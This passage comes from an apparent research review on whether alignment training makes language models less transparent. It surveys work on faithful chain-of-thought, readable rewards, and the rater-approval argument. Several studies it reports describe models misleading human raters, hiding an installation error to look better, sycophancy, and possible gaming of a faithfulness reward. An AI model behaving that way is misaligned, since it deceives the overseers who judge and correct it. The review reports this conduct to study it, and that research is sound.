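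Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were more ambitious and tried to make the whole computation of their weight-sparse transformers traceable. People could in principle follow even the steps by which such a model recognises a false claim about vaccines. But the team tested its models only on simple Python tasks. Steerling works on general text at a practical size, but only its final step is easy to read.

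### Rewarding reasoning that matches the computation

Another approach keeps the ordinary architecture and trains the model to describe its own computation better. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, did this with a measure they call CoT-Interpretability Alignment (CIA), which despite its name has nothing to do with human values. For each response, they check whether the chain of thought describes a particular strategy, and whether a tool that examines the network finds that strategy in use. The score is

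$$\text{CIA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2b}{2b+m} + \frac{2n}{2n+m}\right)$$

where $b$ is the share of responses in which both checks find the strategy, $n$ is the share in which neither does, and $m$ is the share in which they disagree. Each fraction is an *F1 score*, a standard measure of how well one set of yes-or-no labels matches another. Averaging the two stops a model from scoring well just because one answer is much more common.

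One task used questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" The strategy is to recall the spouse, Justin Bieber, and then his mother. Gemma 2 9B wrote out the middle step and showed signs of it internally in 16.4% of responses, and did neither in 29.3%. In the other 54.3%, it wrote a middle step that the tool could not find in the network. These rates give a CIA of 0.448, the average of 0.377 and 0.519.

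The other tasks were answering multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and multiplying two-digit numbers. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a model would write the partial products 282 and 1,410 and then add them. To test whether a model really added them, Hong and colleagues changed one of the written numbers and checked whether the total changed too. They trained a linear probe on the results and used it as the tool for this task.

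Scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759 across three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness, since Gemma was the most accurate on the two-step questions but the least faithful.

Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make the two checks agree. The simplest method was to fine-tune each model on its own responses in which the checks agreed. They also used DPO and GRPO with a reward for a correct answer plus one point for agreement. The best method for each of the nine combinations of model and task raised CIA by an average of 25.5%. This average slightly overstates the gain from any single method, because none was best in every combination. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points on the first two tasks and rose on multiplication.

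Models raised their scores both by changing what they reported and by changing how they reasoned. On multiplication, they began to use the numbers they wrote down. Among responses that became more faithful, changing a partial product altered the outcome in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards. On the two-step questions, training had little effect on the computation, but Qwen3-8B mostly stopped claiming a step it had not taken.

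On the hint task, too, the largest change in Qwen3-8B was that it stopped crediting hints that had not influenced its answer. That makes its reasoning more accurate, but an overseer worries more about hints that influence the answer and go unmentioned. Such omissions occurred in 27% to 30% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and in about 10% from Qwen3-8B. The overall CIA score doesn't show which kind of mismatch the training removed.

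### What happens to a metric that becomes a reward

To check that the models had not just learned to score well on the probe, Hong and colleagues scored them again with a different tool for each task. Every trained model still scored higher than it had before training, though the gains were sometimes much smaller. On the two-step questions, Gemma's best score rose by 0.241 on the probe used in training, but the same model gained only 0.066 on the second tool. The multiplication result is more convincing because changing the written numbers directly tests their effect on the model.

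Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had less success transferring results between tools in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. Like Parcalabescu and Frank, they compared the input words that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation, but they used LIME, which estimates influence with less computation. For each question, they sampled five explanations and used the best and worst matches as a preference pair for DPO.

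On commonsense questions, this raised the average rank correlation between the two sets of influences from 0.18 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B. Training changed accuracy by at most 1.5% across the models and datasets. SFT on the best explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the improvement depended on the contrast with bad explanations. In a small check, three annotators rated explanations from the tuned models almost as plausible as the originals, at 2.88 out of 3 compared with 2.92.

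The improvement mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues estimated influence in another way. When they ranked the same sets of five explanations with LIME and with a method called LIG, the same explanation came first in both rankings about 20% of the time, and the top three overlapped by about 60%. They call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings would agree about as often. They conclude that the methods capture different kinds of influence, but at least one method may mostly be measuring noise when it compares explanations of the same answer. In either case, a higher LIME score is weak evidence that an explanation has become more faithful.

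Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, avoided estimating influence by using the inserted-word test as a reward. The model was rewarded for mentioning the word in its explanation if the word had changed its answer, and for leaving the word out if it had not. The word had changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always mentioned it would be rewarded only half the time. Reinforcement learning raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B.

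They compared this with SFT that taught a model to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed its answer. The model got much better at answering, but its ordinary explanations still didn't mention the words that mattered. Identifying an influence when asked and disclosing it unprompted seem to be separate skills, and only the second helps someone who doesn't know what to ask.

Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The models didn't copy more of the question, but they wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention any inserted word. Shorter explanations avoid false mentions but may also leave out things an overseer would want to know.

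A bigger problem is that the team identified the influential words only once, using the original model. Training then changed the model's answers, so some of those labels probably became wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final tests used the trained model's decisions or the original's, so the gains may be overstated. The team did not measure accuracy on the underlying questions, so any loss of capability is unknown.

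The team ran the same experiment with opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The paper reports identical scores for SFT and reinforcement learning, which is probably a mistake. Training on random words carried over only weakly to opinions in Llama and not at all in Qwen, so a developer can't rely on training with harmless words to make a model disclose a prejudice.

None of these experiments rewarded a model both for answers that people like and for faithful explanations. In the work of Ferreira and colleagues, these two goals conflicted because the reward model penalised honest admissions. A faithfulness reward may work less well when another reward opposes it.

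### Preference training through readable features

Some researchers try to make the effect of alignment training readable even if the model is not. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two Gemma 2 models and let preference training act only through the features of a sparse autoencoder. At one layer, a small added network decides which features to strengthen or weaken for each token. If $x$ is the model's internal state and $v$ lists the changes, the new state is

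$$x' = x + \sum_i v_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Most of the $v_i$ are zero. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the network changed an average of 58 features per token, and researchers could look up a description of each one.

They trained the added network with SimPO and compared the result with a public version of the same model trained with ordinary SimPO. The table includes a later run in which the network could not change style-related features.

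| Gemma 2 9B | Preference loss (lower is better) | Mathematics score | Win rate in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.09 | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| Ordinary SimPO | 2.74 | 77.8 | – |
| SimPO through features | 2.46 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| SimPO through features, no style | 2.62 | 18.6 | 5.6 |

The feature-based version met the training objective better than ordinary SimPO, but its text became incoherent and it could no longer solve any of the math problems.

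Ferrao and colleagues could see what had gone wrong because the changes were readable. The network had more than tripled the share of active features that concerned style, such as punctuation and formatting, and more than halved the share that concerned ethics, safety or honesty. Cancelling its changes to style features raised the loss from 2.46 to 3.21, while cancelling those to ethical features raised it only to 2.67. The network had mostly learned that well-presented answers are preferred. A language model sorted the features into these groups, and its labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

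Ordinary preference training may not work the same way. Ordinary SimPO left the 9-billion-parameter model's mathematics intact, so it must have reached a low loss differently. But in the 2-billion-parameter model, ordinary SimPO also did severe damage, cutting the mathematics score from 53.5 to 4.4. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that SimPO is part of the problem because it has no penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Adding one might keep the text coherent. They present their method as a way to diagnose preference training, not replace it, and the transparent version is currently too damaged to use. However, they tested only one design, acting at a single layer, and a better one may be possible.

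### Reward models that people can read

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replaced the opaque reward model of RLHF with a list. They started from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, and turned it into 329 separate items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores a response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

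$$R = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the initial weights, the team had language models rank responses according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to those rankings. Only 89 items varied enough, or mattered enough to the experiments, to be used.

In the vaccine example, suppose one item rewards accuracy about the source, with a weight of 1, and another rewards avoiding false health claims, with a weight of 2. The "no link" summary scores 0 and 1, for a reward of 2. A bare report of the document's claim scores 1 and 0, for a reward of 1. A report with a disclaimer might score 1 and 0.9, for a reward of 2.8. A developer using an ordinary reward model would see only that the misleading summary beat the bare report, but the list also lets the developer see why and, if that ranking is wrong, raise the weight on accuracy.

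Gaebler and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Gemma 3 12B, where the weights fitted to the model's rankings rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers turned the reward into a penalty, chose the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those responses. The trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. The effect carried over to kinds of text left out of the training, and the method also worked on two other models.

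Limiting the reward to a list can also keep out some biases. The team added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for a job recommendation task. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models they trained, while the list-based ones passed on very little of it. The list has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but no item that could favour one gender's stereotype over another's.

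Even with readable weights, a developer has to choose a balance between conflicting values. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests, for example, made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Scores for general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable as the weights changed, although some trained models scored lower than before training.

Only part of this reward is transparent, since the language model that scores each item is opaque. The model being trained could also learn to exploit any behaviour that the list omits. The team tested only a mild form of training, which picks from a fixed set of responses. Reinforcement learning would be much more likely to exploit gaps in the list.

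The method also leaves the trained model as opaque as any other, because people can read what the training rewarded but not what the model learned from it. The list could, however, include explanations. To score sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues already compare the model's response with the one it gives when the prompt omits the user's opinion. The same comparison shows whether the opinion influenced the answer, so another item could reward the model for admitting that influence. The experiments did not test this, but it would combine rewards for faithful explanations and for acting on human values in one sum, with a visible weight on each.

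## Is there a good argument that the trade-off is unavoidable?

To show that alignment must make models less transparent, an argument would have to apply to every training method. The main candidates come from statistics, learning theory and the way people judge explanations.

### Biases that become part of the model

Rodemann and colleagues define alignment by a model's distance from some target, and they classify it by the kind of target and by when the alignment happens. Alignment is *empirical* if the target is observed human behaviour, such as labellers' choices, and *prescriptive* if the target comes from axioms set out in advance. It is *forward* if it happens before deployment and *backward* if it happens during or after deployment.

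| | Empirical | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | RLHF and DPO | Training on written principles ("constitutional AI") or with rule-based rewards |
| Backward | Changing a model after people inspect explanations of its decisions | Enforcing explicit rules on a deployed model |

Rodemann and colleagues object only to forward empirical alignment. Their argument about opacity has four premises:

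1. People's observed choices are a biased guide to what they value.
2. Forward empirical alignment writes those biases into the model's parameters.
3. Nobody can then separate the biases from what the model learned from its original data.
4. A model is harder to understand when people can't separate the influences on it.

They conclude that forward empirical alignment makes a model more opaque.

The first premise is well supported. Labellers may differ from the people who will use the model, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. More data of the same kind doesn't remove these biases.

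But a biased model can still be transparent. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The model's first rule predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. Readers may think that unfair to young men, but they can see exactly what the model does.

The case for opacity therefore depends on the third premise, which Rodemann and colleagues don't test. Their experiment compares two ways of choosing words from a language model's predictions. The first scored higher on similarity to human writing, and the second scored higher on a formula combining coherence and variety. Human evaluators preferred the second for coherence 66% of the time. This suggests that similarity to human writing is a poor target, but it has nothing to do with opacity. The experiment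 also relies on observed human preferences to decide which target is better.

The third premise is too strong. Researchers who have the checkpoints from before and after alignment can study the difference, and Raina and colleagues could largely undo DPO by subtracting one vector. A weaker version is more plausible. Even if researchers can isolate what alignment added, they may be unable to separate the biases from the values developers wanted.

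This problem remains when developers write the principles down. People can read and debate a written principle and test the model's answers against it. But a neural network still learns the principle through changes to its parameters, where any error in what it learns is as hard to find as a labeller's bias. Rodemann and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of prescriptive alignment because its developers used rule-based rewards for reasoning. R1 is still a neural network, though, and nobody can find those rules by reading its parameters.

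Aligning a model after deployment raises a similar problem. A small, documented edit to a model is transparent, but finding the right edit requires a good explanation of what the model does. Rudin points out that an explanation that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If developers instead retrain the model on people's reactions to the explanations, they add new biases, just as earlier training did.

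The argument is therefore a reason to expect some added opacity whenever developers align a neural network by training it, whatever they train it to do. The added opacity need not be large, since the base model already contains many biases from its training text. It also need not be permanent, because better tools might separate what current ones can't.

### Fewer models to choose from

A more general argument treats transparency as a restriction on which models developers may use. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set it out for models that sort inputs into classes. Let $H$ be all the models a developer could choose, $H_I$ the ones people can understand, and $R(h)$ the error rate of model $h$. Every model in $H_I$ is also in $H$, so

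$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H_I} R(h)$$

The premises are that requiring interpretability removes models without adding any, and that removing options can't improve the best one. So the best interpretable model is no better than the best model overall. The same reasoning works if $R$ measures how often a model fails to act on human values.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak, because "no better" includes "equally good". According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The inequality doesn't establish whether that is the case.

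The inequality also compares the best possible models, which training may not find. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into the lowest error possible in its set and the extra error from learning on limited data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model overall has an error rate of 5% and the best interpretable model has one of 6%. Overfitting adds 4 points when training searches all models, but only 2 when it searches just the interpretable ones, because there are fewer ways to overfit. Requiring interpretability then lowers the trained model's error rate from 9% to 8%.

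This advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows, so it is less likely to help when a model learns to predict text than when it learns from a much smaller set of preferences. Yan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their decorrelation penalty improved DPO.

Interpretable models can also take more computation to learn, even when they are no less accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no fast method can always find a good rule of this form. Learning becomes easy if the answer can instead be a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "A or C or E". With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 64,000 such conditions to choose from, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to follow.

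### Many good models

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The reply to the constraint argument is that many different models are often almost equally accurate on the same dataset. If this group, the *Rashomon set*, is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

The rule for young men comes from one of Rudin's main examples. The full model has three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors into account.

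*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for predicting loan defaults. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time and an interpretable scoring model was right 73.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. A decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72%.

Interpretability can even improve accuracy by helping people find and fix mistakes. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. Gao and colleagues found a weakness in a small language model by tracing how it counted brackets in Python code. It averaged over all the preceding text, so they correctly predicted that very long lists would cause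 errors. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, the set of good models for a task (the Rashomon set) contains simple ones. One version of the argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one nearby that makes similar predictions. A larger Rashomon set has room for more separate neighbourhoods, each containing a simple model.

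*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that randomness in the outcomes makes this more likely. Whether someone will repay a loan depends partly on chance, so a complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in the data. The analyst then has to use simpler models, and a larger share of these perform nearly as well as the best one. In 19 datasets, this share fell as the models became more complex.

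These results don't carry over easily to language models. Rudin and colleagues' claim is mainly about data in tables, and they accept that certain kinds of neural network have a clear advantage on images and text. They also describe two exceptions. The Rashomon set can be very small when a complicated rule produces the outcomes without randomness. A trade-off is also likely when someone approximates a model that has already been chosen, which is what anyone explaining an existing language model has to do.

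*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) suggests that no single answer covers every task. Its main theorem concerns approximating a concept by combining simple rules. For each concept, exactly one of three things is true:

- No combination of the rules approximates it well.
- Combinations can approximate it, but there is no limit to how complicated they may need to be.
- A combination of limited complexity is always enough.

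Nobody has shown which of these applies to a concept such as "respects a person's dignity".

Tests on neural networks give some support to both sides. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) counts such networks as members of the Rashomon set, the group of models with roughly equal accuracy. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) improves accuracy by letting a classifier adjust its concepts within limits. But it compares the classifier with other explainable methods, so it doesn't establish that a model can be made explainable without losing accuracy.

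For language models, the size of the trade-off depends on how much of the model people want to understand. With Steerling-8B's concept layer, the trade-off was small and did not grow with scale, but the layer makes only the last step readable. Gao and colleagues tried to make the whole network readable using sparse models, which needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They think their sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

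*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) confirms that sparsity helps. Many of the remaining weights in these networks can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers still struggle to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. At present, the trade-off exists because of the limits of known methods, not because of the inequality.

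Even Rudin's reply leaves the question about alignment open. Some capable models may be interpretable and others aligned, without any being both. Each extra requirement shrinks the set of acceptable models, and the theory about simple, accurate models doesn't show that any of them also act on human values.

### Reasons that people like

The argument from human approval is specific to alignment. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* and Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, both give versions of it. Its premises are:

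1. Preference optimisation makes a model more likely to give the responses that raters prefer.
2. Raters can't tell whether a stated reason is the real one.
3. The real reason is sometimes less appealing than an invented one.

In those cases, training favours the invented reason.

All three premises are needed. If raters could recognise the real reason and cared about honesty, they could reward the model for giving it. If the real and invented reasons were equally appealing, training would not push the model towards either. The argument is strongest in cases like Math Book, where the real reason was a forbidden shortcut and the reward model penalised honest admissions.

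Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the second premise mathematically. Suppose $s$ is what a model did, $o(s)$ is the part a rater sees, and $G(s)$ is how good the result really was. The rater forms a belief $B$ about what might have happened. RLHF then trains the model to maximise

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

which is how good the result looks to the rater. If the rater sees everything, $B$ puts all its weight on what really happened, so $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$ and the problem disappears.

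In their example, an AI assistant tries to install some software and fails. It can leave the error message visible or hide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −2, a hidden failure −3, and changing nothing 0. A rater who sees no error thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the rater values what they see at −0.3. Training therefore favours hiding the failure over leaving it visible, although hiding it is worse.

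Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF produces a suboptimal policy because raters see only part of what happens, the model must be making its results look better than they are, giving up some performance to make a good impression, or both. They also study a partial remedy, in which training accounts for what raters can and can't see. In some cases this recovers the raters' true preferences, but in others their choices don't contain enough information to do so.

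*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this kind of failure in human evaluators. RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points on question answering and programming but barely improved correctness. On question answering, the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with one reward model and from 42.9% to 58.5% with another. Answers became more correct when the researchers based the reward on correctness, so the problem was what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

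That study measured whether answers were correct, which people can check given enough time. It is harder to check whether explanations are faithful. Admoni and colleagues call faithfulness "inherently inaccessible to human annotators". The second premise is therefore nearly always true for ordinary raters.

But developers don't have to rely on ordinary raters. They can remove a clue from a prompt, rerun it, and tell the rater whether the answer changed, or they can reward a model directly for mentioning what influenced it. Both approaches have had some success in experiments. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards explanations for their effect on people's decisions instead of for whether people like them, although an explanation could lead to good decisions and still misdescribe the model.

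The argument from approval therefore shows only that a model trained on uninformed approval will sometimes learn to give false reasons. But approval is only a stand-in for human values, so a model that misleads its raters to win their approval has not become better aligned. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) concludes that pursuing plausibility in explanations is itself an ethical issue.

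### Shared concepts

Another argument is that alignment should make models easier to understand, because acting on human values seems to require concepts such as harm, consent and dignity. If a model uses the same concepts as people do, its decisions should be easier for them to follow.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) supports the second step. It defines interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a particular person, which depends on how well its concepts match that person's. For example, if a model approves a picture of a red sports car, highlighting the important pixels doesn't show whether it responded to "car", "red" or "sporty", but an explanation in terms of those concepts would. The right concepts also depend on the audience, since a doctor can use the word "intraepithelial" and most patients can't.

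This standard is stricter than *disentanglement*, in which each part of a model's representation carries information about only one property of the input. For example, a unit that responds only to colour is disentangled, but a person couldn't interpret its values if they put the colours in an order that makes no sense to anyone. Giving a concept a familiar name isn't enough either, because information about other concepts can leak into its representation.

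The argument's first step is weak, because alignment training rewards behaviour, and a model can behave well using concepts that match human ones only in familiar cases. Preference optimisation also seems to do little to improve the match. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the trained models kept most of their original features, and DPO made good and bad answers harder to tell apart with a simple probe.

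If developers did train models to share human concepts, alignment and transparency would go together, but both might then trade off against capability. Rodemann and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, became stronger than a version trained on them. They also cite work that extracted strategies beyond human skill from a chess program trained without human guidance. A model limited to concepts that people already have might miss such discoveries.

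### Honesty as one of the values

Developers also count honesty among the values they want models to act on. Both Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, include honesty. If an aligned model must be honest, it can't become more aligned by hiding its reasons or misreporting a document.

Honesty doesn't help with interpretability. An honest model may be as unable to describe its own computation as a person is to describe what their neurons are doing. Honesty more directly affects whether a model gives its real reasons, as far as it can identify them, and whether its summaries match their sources.

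For those kinds of transparency, counting honesty as a value makes the trade-off one between different parts of alignment. Suppose training raises a model's score for avoiding harm by 20 points and lowers its score for honesty by 10. If the two count equally, the model has become more aligned overall, and a single combined score hides the loss of honesty. If honesty counts three times as much, the same model has become less aligned. Separate scores are more informative because they show both changes, however the values are weighted.

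Treating the trade-off as a conflict between values makes it easier to see when developers can avoid it. In the vaccine summary, the model can resolve the apparent conflict between honesty and avoiding harm by reporting the claim with a disclaimer. Other conflicts are harder to remove. If a model refuses to help with a weapon and explains exactly which detail made the request dangerous, the explanation could help someone build it. The model can still be honest by saying that it is withholding part of its reason, but the user will know less about why it refused.
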